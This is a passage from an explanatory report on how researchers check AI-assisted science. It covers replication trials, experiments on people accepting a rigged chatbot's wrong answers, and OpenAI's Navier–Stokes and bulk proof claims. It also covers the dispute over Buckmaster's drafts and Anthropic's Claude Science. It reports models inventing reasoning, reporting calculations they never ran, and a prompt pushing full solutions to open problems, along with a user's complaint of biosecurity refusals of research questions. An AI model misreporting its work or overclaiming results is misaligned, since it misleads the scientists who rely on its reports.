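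Time spent prompting is another possible explanation, though not for the first task, reproducing the numbers. AI-assisted teams took 11 minutes longer on average, which is less than 3% of the day and not statistically significant. Prompting could still have used up time during the search for errors. AI-assisted teams found slightly more minor errors, so ChatGPT may have drawn their attention away from serious ones.

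People may also have tried harder without ChatGPT, since everyone knew which kind of team they were in. Brodeur and colleagues point out that researchers who are proud of their coding had a reason to prove their skill in a human-only team, while those with ChatGPT could leave some of the responsibility to it.

The chat transcripts are public and could settle much of the question of why AI-assisted teams missed errors. For each known error a team missed, someone could check whether the team had shown ChatGPT the faulty code and how it replied. If ChatGPT usually approved the code, the teams accepted wrong answers. If the teams never asked about that part of the code, lack of time or effort is more likely. Without such an analysis, we can say that AI assistance reduced the detection of major errors in this trial, but "automation bias" is a guess about why.

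### Trials since 2024

The AI-led teams' 37% success rate is now out of date. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window, and participants complained of invented reasoning, long debugging loops and conversations that became too long for the model to process. The figure is also imprecise, because 13 successes in 35 are statistically compatible with a true rate between about 23% and 54%. Brodeur and colleagues describe the 37% as a lower bound on what AI can do.

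Current coding agents can run code and fix its errors without a person copying text back and forth. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks and reached the conclusion in the title. They used only studies whose results were either fully reproducible or impossible to reproduce because data were missing, so that any failure would be due to the agent rather than broken files.

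*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) compares how well a human team and an AI system replicated a single article, published by Bryson in 1996. The human team spent about 45 hours writing code to repeat the analysis. Its results were slightly more accurate on some demographic variables, but the AI system came closer on two other tables, including the one with the central finding, and on the figure. The human team also noticed that the article left some choices open, such as how to build its scale of racism, which tempts a replicator to adjust the code until the numbers match. An AI system can do this too, and much faster, so a close match is weak evidence that it used the original method.

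Experiments in which a person works with a newer agent are more relevant to the games. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five evaluators made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social science papers, some by hand and some with an agent running on GPT-5.4. Each paper had at least one attempt of each kind, so a hard paper could not count against only one method. The evaluators also wrote the study and selected the papers. Each attempt aimed to reproduce one specified result, which is closer to the 2024 task in which ChatGPT made no difference than to the search for errors.

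Better agents could help or hinder that search. An agent that finds more errors leaves fewer for its user to miss, but a user who has seen it give forty correct answers has more reason to skip checking the next one. In their review of earlier research, Brodeur and colleagues note that people working with AI often do no better than the AI alone, and sometimes do worse because they trust it too much or too little.

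### A chatbot with rigged answers

Psychology offers much more direct evidence that people accept wrong output. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran experiments in which 1,372 people answered questions designed to tempt them into a mistake. A question of this type might be, "If a notebook and a pen cost £11 together, and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen, how much is the pen?" Many people want to answer £1, but the pen costs 50p.

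Most participants could consult a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, beside each question. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access to it, whether or not they consulted it, answered 71.0% correctly when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Access also raised their confidence by 11.7 points out of 100, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

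Across the experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they submitted that answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. These figures exclude the many questions that participants answered without consulting the chatbot. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on 52.8% of the questions where its answer was wrong and accepted the answer in 79.8% of those cases, so they submitted its wrong answer on about 42% of all the questions where it was wrong.

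The 73.2% also overstates the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to give anyway. In the first experiment, the faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points. If it affected only the answers of people who consulted it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of those cases, which is still a large effect for an optional tool. In most of the other cases, the participant would have been wrong without it.

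Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's judgment without critical thought. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but still judges the result. Their measure can't fully separate the two, because it counts everyone who submitted the chatbot's wrong answer as having surrendered, including anyone who thought about the explanation and found it convincing.

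Other experiments had similar results. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the effect in its title occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the faulty chatbot, while people who did well on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also links a dislike of effortful thinking to being easier to persuade. Its measure of general susceptibility to persuasion showed a relationship in the same direction in three experiments, but this was statistically reliable only in one of them and in the pooled data.

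These experiments are weak evidence about scientists. Shaw and Nave recruited their participants through a university laboratory and Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. The participants had little at stake and no special expertise, and they were answering puzzles chosen because most people's first thought is wrong. A researcher who checks a result has relevant training, a reputation to protect and data to test the answer against. But anyone can check the price of a pen in seconds, while checking a regression may take a day, so a busy scientist is more tempted to accept the answer. The experiments make it plausible that scientists sometimes accept answers without checking them, but they don't measure how often.

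### Whether expertise protects

In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) thinks scientists shouldn't count on being able to resist that influence, although they probably enjoy effortful thinking more than most people do, which is one reason to expect them to. He describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without cancer-detection software. The six most skilled readers became worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used it.

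This is the most relevant of his examples, but it involves only six people. If the researchers identified the best readers by their scores without the software, some of the decline could also be regression to the mean.

Requarth also gives examples of expert error that don't involve AI. German legal professionals gave sentences that leaned towards the number they had just rolled on loaded dice. A manipulated asking price swayed estate agents as much as it swayed students, but the students admitted its influence while the agents mostly denied it. These studies suggest that when scientists say AI has not influenced them, as they often do, their word is poor evidence even if it is sincere.

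He also draws a distinction that the replication games did not test. Experts have the subject knowledge needed to notice that a suggestion is wrong, but noticing that their whole sense of a problem has shifted is a different skill. A neuroscientist could reject every comment a chatbot makes on her grant proposal and still spend the afternoon on the weakness it pointed out instead of a more important one.

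Knowing how AI works doesn't seem to be a reliable defence either. Requarth cites an experiment in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school entrance test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately, though this doesn't mean they accepted more wrong answers. In the replication games, AI-assisted teams with more AI experience found errors somewhat faster, but the result was just short of statistical significance. Experience may help people use a tool more effectively without helping them recognise when its output is wrong.

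According to Requarth, nobody has yet followed scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing. He concedes that science may attract people who resist such influence better than the participants in these studies. The replication games came closer to such a study than most experiments because researchers did real checking work, but each team had only one day and worked on an article the organisers had chosen.

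### Illusions of understanding and lost skills

A scientist can also accept correct output and be left with less understanding than she thinks she has. In an interview for Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett describe three illusions that could result from using AI in research. With the illusion of explanatory depth, people mistake knowledge they can look up, or that someone around them has, for knowledge of their own. With the illusion of exploratory breadth, a researcher believes that she has considered every question worth asking, when she has considered only the ones that AI tools handle well. With the illusion of objectivity, she assumes that a tool has no point of view, or combines all of them, although people with particular views and data built it. Crockett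 fears that scientists will end up "producing more while understanding less". (She and Messeri also worry that whole fields will converge on the same questions.)

Of the three illusions, the illusion of explanatory depth has the best support. Messeri and Crockett cite research in which people who had used a search engine overestimated what they knew, and students who had used AI assistants overestimated how well they understood a topic. The extra confidence of Shaw and Nave's participants is consistent with these findings. The other two illusions are plausible, but in the interview they are supported by argument rather than research.

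One reply is that science has always worked like this. Few biologists could build their own microscope, and many researchers run statistical software whose methods they couldn't derive. Shaw and Nave themselves accept that relying on a statistically superior system can be the best choice. The reply is convincing for a tool with a well-measured error rate, such as AlphaFold, whose users know when to distrust it. It is much less convincing for a research agent, because nobody knows its error rate on a new question. Ding and colleagues conclude that giving an agent autonomy is unsafe, however well it performs, when scientists can't match their trust to its reliability.

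Part of the worry about lost skills is who will check results in ten years' time. In *Who Do You Trust More* (2026), the neuroscientists Hong and Drew worry most about early-career scientists, who may hand over troubleshooting and the criticism of ideas before they have learned to do either. They also suspect that young researchers will take their ideas to a chatbot because it is patient and agreeable, while a senior colleague may be slow, harsh or playing office politics. Both concerns are plausible, but Hong and Drew offer no measurements. The best evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors who had used AI during endoscopy, which examines the inside of the body with a camera, became worse at diagnosis without it. Endoscopists repeat the same visual task, so their experience may be a poor guide to how quickly a researcher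 would lose the ability to criticise an argument.

Some of these skills may stop mattering, as long division did, but the AI-led teams show the risk of assuming so. Their members knew how to run and read statistical code, but the rules kept them from using that knowledge on the files, so they were in roughly the same position as a supervisor without the skill. When ChatGPT got stuck, they struggled to get it working again. Agents now get stuck less often, but the problems they still can't solve probably need a skilled person.

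Some people may gain skills instead. Focus group participants said ChatGPT helped less experienced coders attempt more ambitious analyses, but a one-day event could not show whether those coders could later do those analyses alone.

### What reduces reliance

Warnings seem to do little to reduce a computer's influence on people. Requarth describes an experiment in which people wrote essays on contested issues, such as the death penalty, with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, and telling them about the bias, before or afterwards, made no difference. In a 1997 experiment, people knew that a computer's praise had nothing to do with their performance and still rated themselves more highly after receiving it.

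Combining payment with feedback works better. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were more discerning rather than just more suspicious. But most of them still followed most of the bad advice. The experiment also didn't test payment and feedback separately, so it can't show how much each contributed.

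Researchers usually don't get immediate feedback. A laboratory could imitate it by planting a few known errors in code or reports, asking its members to check the material with their usual AI tools, and then telling them what they missed. Allowing enough time would also help. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question reduced to 6.2% the share of cases in which people rejected a wrong answer and got the question right.

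Designers can also build in a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes users think before they accept an AI's output. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos whose title states that such steps can reduce overreliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to plans and drafts written by an AI. Participants rated whether the AI's work was ready, examined its assumptions or considered what-if questions about it, and then rated it again. The researchers recorded how often people changed their minds and separately measured the accuracy of their feedback. The separate measure is essential because a forcing step could also make people reject sound work.

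When agents produce work in bulk, people need a way to decide how much of it to check. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable, but its comparison of different set-ups had only 20 runs per condition. With so few runs, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and the paper rightly treats its findings about how people and AI complement each other as exploratory.

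Random audits are a more modest option. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes agents that find studies of human–AI collaboration, extract their results and keep a meta-analysis up to date. The researchers reviewed a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent drew its own samples of 30. The auditing agent agreed with 90% of the decisions about which papers looked relevant, and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size among the extracted results. The researchers call their review a sanity check, and an auditing agent may share the blind spots of the agents it audits. Even for a perfect auditor, finding no errors in 30 papers rules out only error rates above about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require finding no errors in 300 papers.

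## Discoveries announced by AI companies: OpenAI's mathematics and Anthropic's enzyme

In September 2026, two companies that sell AI systems to researchers announced discoveries of their own. OpenAI said its agents had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. Anthropic said it had used its model, Claude, to find a possible successor to the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A computer can check the steps of a proof, but someone has to test an enzyme in a laboratory. Outsiders also need each company's own records to determine how it reached its result.

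### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and aircraft designers and weather forecasters rely on them. For a fluid whose density is always 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. Viscosity tends to smooth out the motion. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

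OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a blowup in a fluid that starts at rest. A smooth outside force sets up a vortex, which spirals inwards and becomes longer and thinner as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. An infinite force would make the problem trivial, so the fluid's own motion has to cause the blowup. Several terms in the momentum equation grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

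OpenAI started the project on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four acceptable answers. Under answers A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space or in a repeating pattern. Under answers C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, a fluid can blow up in these two settings. OpenAI gave the different versions to separate groups of agents running on an unreleased model. About 100 agents first found a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached answer C, and with it D, 88 hours after the start. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours producing and checking a version in Lean,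 a language for formal proofs.

A fluid might blow up under a well-chosen force but never without one, so answer A could also be true. Scientific American reports that many experts think of the problem as having no force, and that it isn't clear whether the method can work without one. OpenAI has solved the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but some mathematicians may think it did so through a loophole.

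Charles Fefferman, who wrote the problem's official description, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, "I was thrilled that the problem was solved." The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) was slightly more cautious, calling the announcement a milestone and saying that the problem "may finally have been resolved". The Clay Institute's position, according to La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor*, is that the problem has apparently been solved but the review will take time. The Institute's rules require publication in an approved academic outlet and then a waiting period, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. The waiting period is two years, so the Institute could not have formally confirmed the solution by December 2026.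 OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

### What a formal proof settles

Suppose a mathematician wants a formal proof that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. She could write the statement as

∀ a b, Odd a → Odd b → Even (a + b)

which means that for all a and b, if a is odd and b is odd, then a + b is even. For the proof, she writes a as 2m + 1 and b as 2n + 1. Then a + b = 2m + 2n + 2 = 2(m + n + 1), which is twice a whole number. Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions and the earlier steps. If it accepts the proof, and the file has no placeholders where steps are missing, nobody needs to go through the algebra again.

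But she might have written this by mistake:

∃ a b, Odd a ∧ Odd b ∧ Even (a + b)

This means only that some pair of odd numbers has an even sum. The example 1 + 1 = 2 proves it, and Lean accepts that proof too. Only a person who knows what she meant can notice the mistake, by reading the statement and its definitions. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or worth knowing, and this one has been known for over two thousand years.

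In 2022 a reader noticed that a formal problem in OpenAI's work had an f where it should have had a g. Polu (2022), one of the researchers, replied that the typo made the problem much easier than intended, though the proof was still valid for the mistyped version.

Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that the two contain different arguments, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, so the mismatch probably doesn't threaten the result. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one of them, and mathematicians have to check the one in the paper by hand.

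The novelty of a mathematical result has to be checked separately from its correctness. In August OpenAI published a set of results from Astra and said there had been no progress on the main result for these problems in at least ten years. Experts who read the nearly 250 pages told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. A formal proof can't reveal this, because it only shows that the steps are valid.

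The Navier–Stokes paper cites its main predecessors. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a blowup from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so their results did not meet the prize conditions. The agents found a construction in which the combined force is smooth. That is a major achievement, but a smaller one than solving a 90-year-old problem from scratch, and Fefferman calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

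### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 21 September, OpenAI claimed in a post titled *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had solved more than 100 other open problems. Mathematicians complained that they couldn't assess claims without proofs. On 6 October, OpenAI released the proofs in 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

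One of the claims concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It implies that a certain function is never zero where the real part of its input is greater than 1/2. The manuscript claims to prove this for real parts greater than 7/8, when nobody had proved it for any fixed number below 1. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who did this would win an instant Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

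Most of the results had no formal proof when OpenAI released them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the 372 solved problems had one, or 34%. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's own figure, which is that the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts had formal proofs, or 42%. The two counts use different units, since one family can contain several manuscripts. OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it has acknowledged that the level of checking varies and that results without a formal proof may contain errors.

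By 8 October OpenAI had revised more than a dozen manuscripts and withdrawn three because of a sign error. thezvi (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from a group without Lean proofs. Three withdrawals among roughly 420 manuscripts without a formal proof is a low rate, but it is weak evidence that the rest are correct, because many of the papers run to more than 100 pages and readers had had only two days to check them.

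Picking the best of many machine learning results inflates the score, but a correct proof stays correct no matter how many other attempts failed. The number of attempts still matters for proofs that Lean hasn't checked. Suppose the model truly solved 350 of the 4,000 problems and produced a wrong but convincing proof for 1% of the other 3,650. About 37 of its 387 apparent solutions, or 9%, would then be false. With a 5% rate, about a third would be false. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI presumably rejected many bad proofs before publishing. But according to thezvi, its prompts told the model to present a full solution even if a problem was open, which does little to encourage it to admit failure.

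OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve. These data would help outsiders estimate its reliability, as would a test on problems chosen by someone else. In February 2026, mathematicians ran such a test, called First Proof, using ten research problems they had not published. Google DeepMind says its system Aletheia did best, solving six. Aletheia pairs a proof generator with a checker that works in ordinary language.

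OpenAI consulted an advisory group of nine mathematicians on the release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* states that the group confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, because nine people could not have refereed 722 papers in the roughly two weeks between the group's announcement and the release.

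The group had asked companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind their results. OpenAI gave only average computing use, not figures for each problem, and did not publish the prompts. It told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT replied that until others can use the model and repeat this, people should "treat any claims about one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified". His objection applies to OpenAI's account of how it found the proofs, not to the proofs, which mathematicians can check without access to the model.

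### More proofs than readers

Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "serious 'proof indigestion'", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. The October release shows how quickly this could happen. One referee spending two weeks on each of the 719 remaining manuscripts would need about 28 years to read them all.

Mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they have never studied, and a theorem that Lean has checked is safer to use this way than most. But the complaint is about understanding as well as checking. In an open letter, 28 Fields medallists warned that AI companies were using open problems as benchmarks, which could close off lines of inquiry before they produced new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. In The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of *Quanta*,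 similarly said that mathematicians value many problems for the ideas they stumble on while trying to solve them, whereas AI models "just skip to the end".

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, used AI systems to find a blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth external force. Their work shows that people can verify a proof well before they understand it. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". The proof passed verification in Lean, a proof checker, on 22 August, but more than two weeks later the two mathematicians still had no readable version, despite working on it around the clock.

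Alex Davies, who leads work on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, describes a hopeful future in which machines make the discoveries while mathematicians work to understand them and choose the next questions. OpenAI has promised to fund conferences on its results and to improve the explanations in future papers. But according to The Week, some researchers have already stopped listing open conjectures in their papers so that bots can't collect them, and others publish too early for fear that an AI will get there first. Publishing too early widens the validation gap because the same number of readers must check work that is less finished.

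### Buckmaster's drafts in Codex

Buckmaster and Alpöge shared this fear. They had worked together privately for about a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and they kept their drafts in Codex. When they learned that word of their progress had reached OpenAI, they hurried to release their results, publishing them late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

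Buckmaster also disclosed that he had asked OpenAI whether its model had used their drafts. By his account, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but Bubeck would not say whether it had been trained on any. Buckmaster stressed that he was not accusing anyone, but OpenAI's approach made him suspicious. He says that almost nobody else he knew of was trying to solve the prize problem with a smooth force, and that a model given only the problem statement would not arrive at this approach within days.

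OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was published, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It acknowledges that the rumour prompted its effort and recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. It also says that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result needs no outside force. At first it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Days later, according to La Opinión, it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the two months before the announcement could not have influenced the system in any way.

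The choice of route is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem. Answers C and D in the official problem allow a smooth force, and OpenAI assigned groups of agents to both. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their method, and the agents could search a stored copy of the internet. But OpenAI's denial relies on records that only OpenAI has. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* notes that OpenAI trains on data from individual Codex accounts unless the user opts out. The two months OpenAI ruled out include August, when the pair made their breakthrough, but not the preceding months of slower work.

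An independent auditor could settle much of this by examining the model's training data, the settings on Buckmaster's account, and the 2.7 million messages that the agents exchanged while solving the problem. De-identification removes names and email addresses, but the auditor could still search the training data for a distinctive chain of equations. If the messages have reliable timestamps, they should show when the decisive idea first appeared and what the agents had just read. OpenAI says it offered the pair access to all its prompts, but prompts can't show what a model learned in training.

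Comparing the proofs would also help. The two teams drew on the same published papers, so a general resemblance is weak evidence. An unusual step or mistake found only in the private drafts and OpenAI's proof would be much harder to explain from those papers. A lack of such overlap would not clear OpenAI completely, since a model can learn an idea and express it differently.

OpenAI could also repeat the experiment with a version of the model that was never trained on the drafts. Success would show that the model could have solved the problem without them, though not that it did so the first time. A single failure would be only weak evidence that the model needed the drafts, because the first success may have involved luck. The test would be expensive, since Bubeck estimates that the original effort used several million dollars' worth of computing, and OpenAI put the cost to a customer at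 $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

Even if an audit found no problems, the two results would be less independent than if the teams had never heard of each other. A rumour that someone has solved a problem is useful because it suggests that a solution exists and is within reach.

### Anthropic's enzyme

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a possible successor to CRISPR and said that AI-powered biology was on an "exponential trend", according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. CRISPR editing relies on an enzyme that bacteria use against viruses. A short strand of RNA guides the enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts.

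Biologists have to confirm a rival to CRISPR by experiment, not by checking an argument. They first have to make the enzyme, mix it with DNA and see whether and where it acts, alongside a control that lacks a necessary part. An enzyme that works in a test tube may do nothing in a human cell, so they then have to repeat the experiment in human cells and sequence the cells' DNA to look for changes in the wrong places. To call it a successor, they would also need to show that it does something better than existing CRISPR enzymes on the same targets. Another laboratory should be able to repeat all of this. Treatments for patients would need years of further tests, so "potential successor" is partly a forecast.

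How much Claude contributed is a separate question. A company could truthfully say it had discovered an enzyme using Claude if the model had proposed the enzyme, found it in a database or only analysed the measurements. Claude would deserve less credit if scientists had given it most of the answer.

A reviewer could use dated laboratory notebooks and the full record of what people told Claude and how it replied to separate what the scientists had already established from what Claude added, and to check whether anyone tested the addition. The reviewer should also find out whether Claude had trained on unpublished work from other laboratories. A model can look more original than it is if readers see its conclusion but not the material it received, as in the Imperial College case, where Co-Scientist matched an unpublished answer.

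None of this affects whether the enzyme works. A laboratory could confirm every measurement and still have no idea who discovered it.

### When the toolmaker makes the discovery

AI companies sell their systems to scientists and also do scientific research themselves, whereas they sell to accountants and publishers without entering those businesses. They give several reasons for doing research. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, says he wants to understand the universe. "We just genuinely care about this endeavour," says Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, who points out that many of its staff used to be scientists or mathematicians. OpenAI also says it published the Navier–Stokes result to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. Research can also make money. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of DeepMind, has 17 candidate drug molecules in development.

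Hindustan Times argues that AI companies probably pursue such discoveries mainly to improve their models. Pushmeet Kohli, who runs Google DeepMind's science team, says that science and mathematics "act as the playground, the grand challenges that we give to AI". Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, and a computer can check a formal proof of an unsolved problem even though nobody knew the answer beforehand. There has been speculation that OpenAI's October papers were a by-product of such training. If so, that would explain a lot about the papers, because a proof is useful as a training signal as soon as Lean accepts it, even if it lacks the explanation that mathematicians need to follow it.

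These motives are compatible with good science, and universities also like publicity and money. But a company that makes research tools and also claims discoveries can end up competing with its own customers. Buckmaster was using one of OpenAI's products to work on a problem that OpenAI then set out to solve. He says Bubeck proposed that he write up OpenAI's proof without Alpöge as a co-author, because Alpöge works at Anthropic. Buckmaster declined. *Quanta* notes that the parties describe their discussions differently. Anthropic offers scientists a product called Claude Science, so it has an interest in assuring them that it won't use their findings in its own discoveries.

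The company also controls most of the evidence about how the discovery happened and decides when to release it. According to Scientific American, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal. Outside advice is a limited check on this control. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes the mathematics advisory group as independent but also says that OpenAI formed it. OpenAI was free to ignore the request for prompts, whereas a journal can refuse to publish until an author supplies what the referees ask for.

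On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more major results and published the model's output for two of them. The third is a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe fundamental particles, is mathematically sound. Proving this is part of another Millennium problem. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This is a sensible response to complaints about floods of unchecked papers, but OpenAI would have been wiser to wait for the committee before announcing the result.

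## One system in many laboratories: who validates it

AI companies sell research agents to scientists far more often than they announce discoveries. Anthropic released Claude Science, an app for scientists, on 30 June 2026. Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 scientists a free or discounted one-year subscription to a plan that includes the app. A fault in such a widely used product can cause many laboratories to make the same mistake at around the same time, while each assumes that someone else has tested the product.

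### Inside Claude Science

Claude Science is a research agent that works from plain-language requests, and most of what is new in it is outside the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab*, the app ran at launch on models Anthropic already sold, including Claude Opus 4.8.

Connectors link the agent to outside databases and tools. Anthropic's *Getting Started with Claude Science* lists PubMed for biomedical papers, ChEMBL for the measured effects of drug-like molecules, Benchling for a laboratory's own notebooks, and two servers for preprints, which no journal has reviewed. If two laboratories ask which proteins a drug binds, the agent will probably use the same database entries to answer both, including any wrong ones.

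Each saved file comes with a provenance record of the code, software environment and conversation that produced it. Anthropic makes saved versions permanent, so later edits can't overwrite them. These records are a partial log trace, and few human analysts keep records as good.

The app also has a reviewer, a separate agent that checks Claude's answers against the record of what ran. It looks for calculations that Claude reported but never ran, numbers that contradict their source file, and citations that don't support the claim. Anthropic says the reviewer does not rerun analyses or judge whether the method suited the question. It runs automatically on the more expensive plans but is off by default on the Pro plan, and each review uses some of the subscriber's allowance.

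A claim can match the record and still be wrong. One biologist asked Claude Science to check an image in which software had outlined the cells. The agent flagged some unusually large cells, and the biologist concluded that the tissue had large cells. In fact, the agent had chosen an outlining method that didn't suit the tissue. A reviewer that only compares claims with the record would have no basis for flagging that choice. Anthropic warns that the reviewer doesn't eliminate errors, tells users to verify results before relying on them, and says the app is not for clinical or diagnostic use.

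### What the early users found

Anthropic gave early access to Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in Seattle. Mackenzie interviewed both, along with Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, for *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*.

Francis said the agent's lists of proposed next steps very often included the three he already had in mind and a couple he hadn't thought of. Some led nowhere, but his team found that out sooner. He complained that the model refused some questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours because of its biosecurity rules. Early testers asked for a "replication" button that would make the agent recheck its output sceptically, and Francis said this rechecking noticeably improved accuracy.

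Lecoq used the app to write literature reviews. Previously, a review could take his team up to two years. He now has about ten, many of them over 100 pages. He praised the app's record of where each fact came from, but it made occasional mistakes, so his team had to check the reviews carefully. It also couldn't read papers behind paywalls, and it was worse than people at connecting distant ideas and at weighing the quality of papers rather than their number. The paywall is the most worrying limitation for a shared product, since every laboratory without its own licensed access will miss the same papers.

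Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) reports that Francis's group independently validated the app's results and did its analyses in about a tenth of the usual time. The group had started this work before the app existed, so it could compare the app's results with earlier work. This makes the validation a better test than most, but the announcement gives no count of analyses or errors.

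Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), from Harvard and Heidelberg, ran a more independent study, *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*. They watched ten biologists, including the one with the large cells, use Claude Science on their own tissue images for about an hour each. All ten said they wouldn't trust a result they couldn't see, even with a full explanation and the code. The agent's pictures were all static, so four biologists opened the images in napari, a viewer they already used. One needed 24 minutes to get a working view after the first attempt failed. Another suspected an error, compared the agent's output with the raw data and found that the agent was right.

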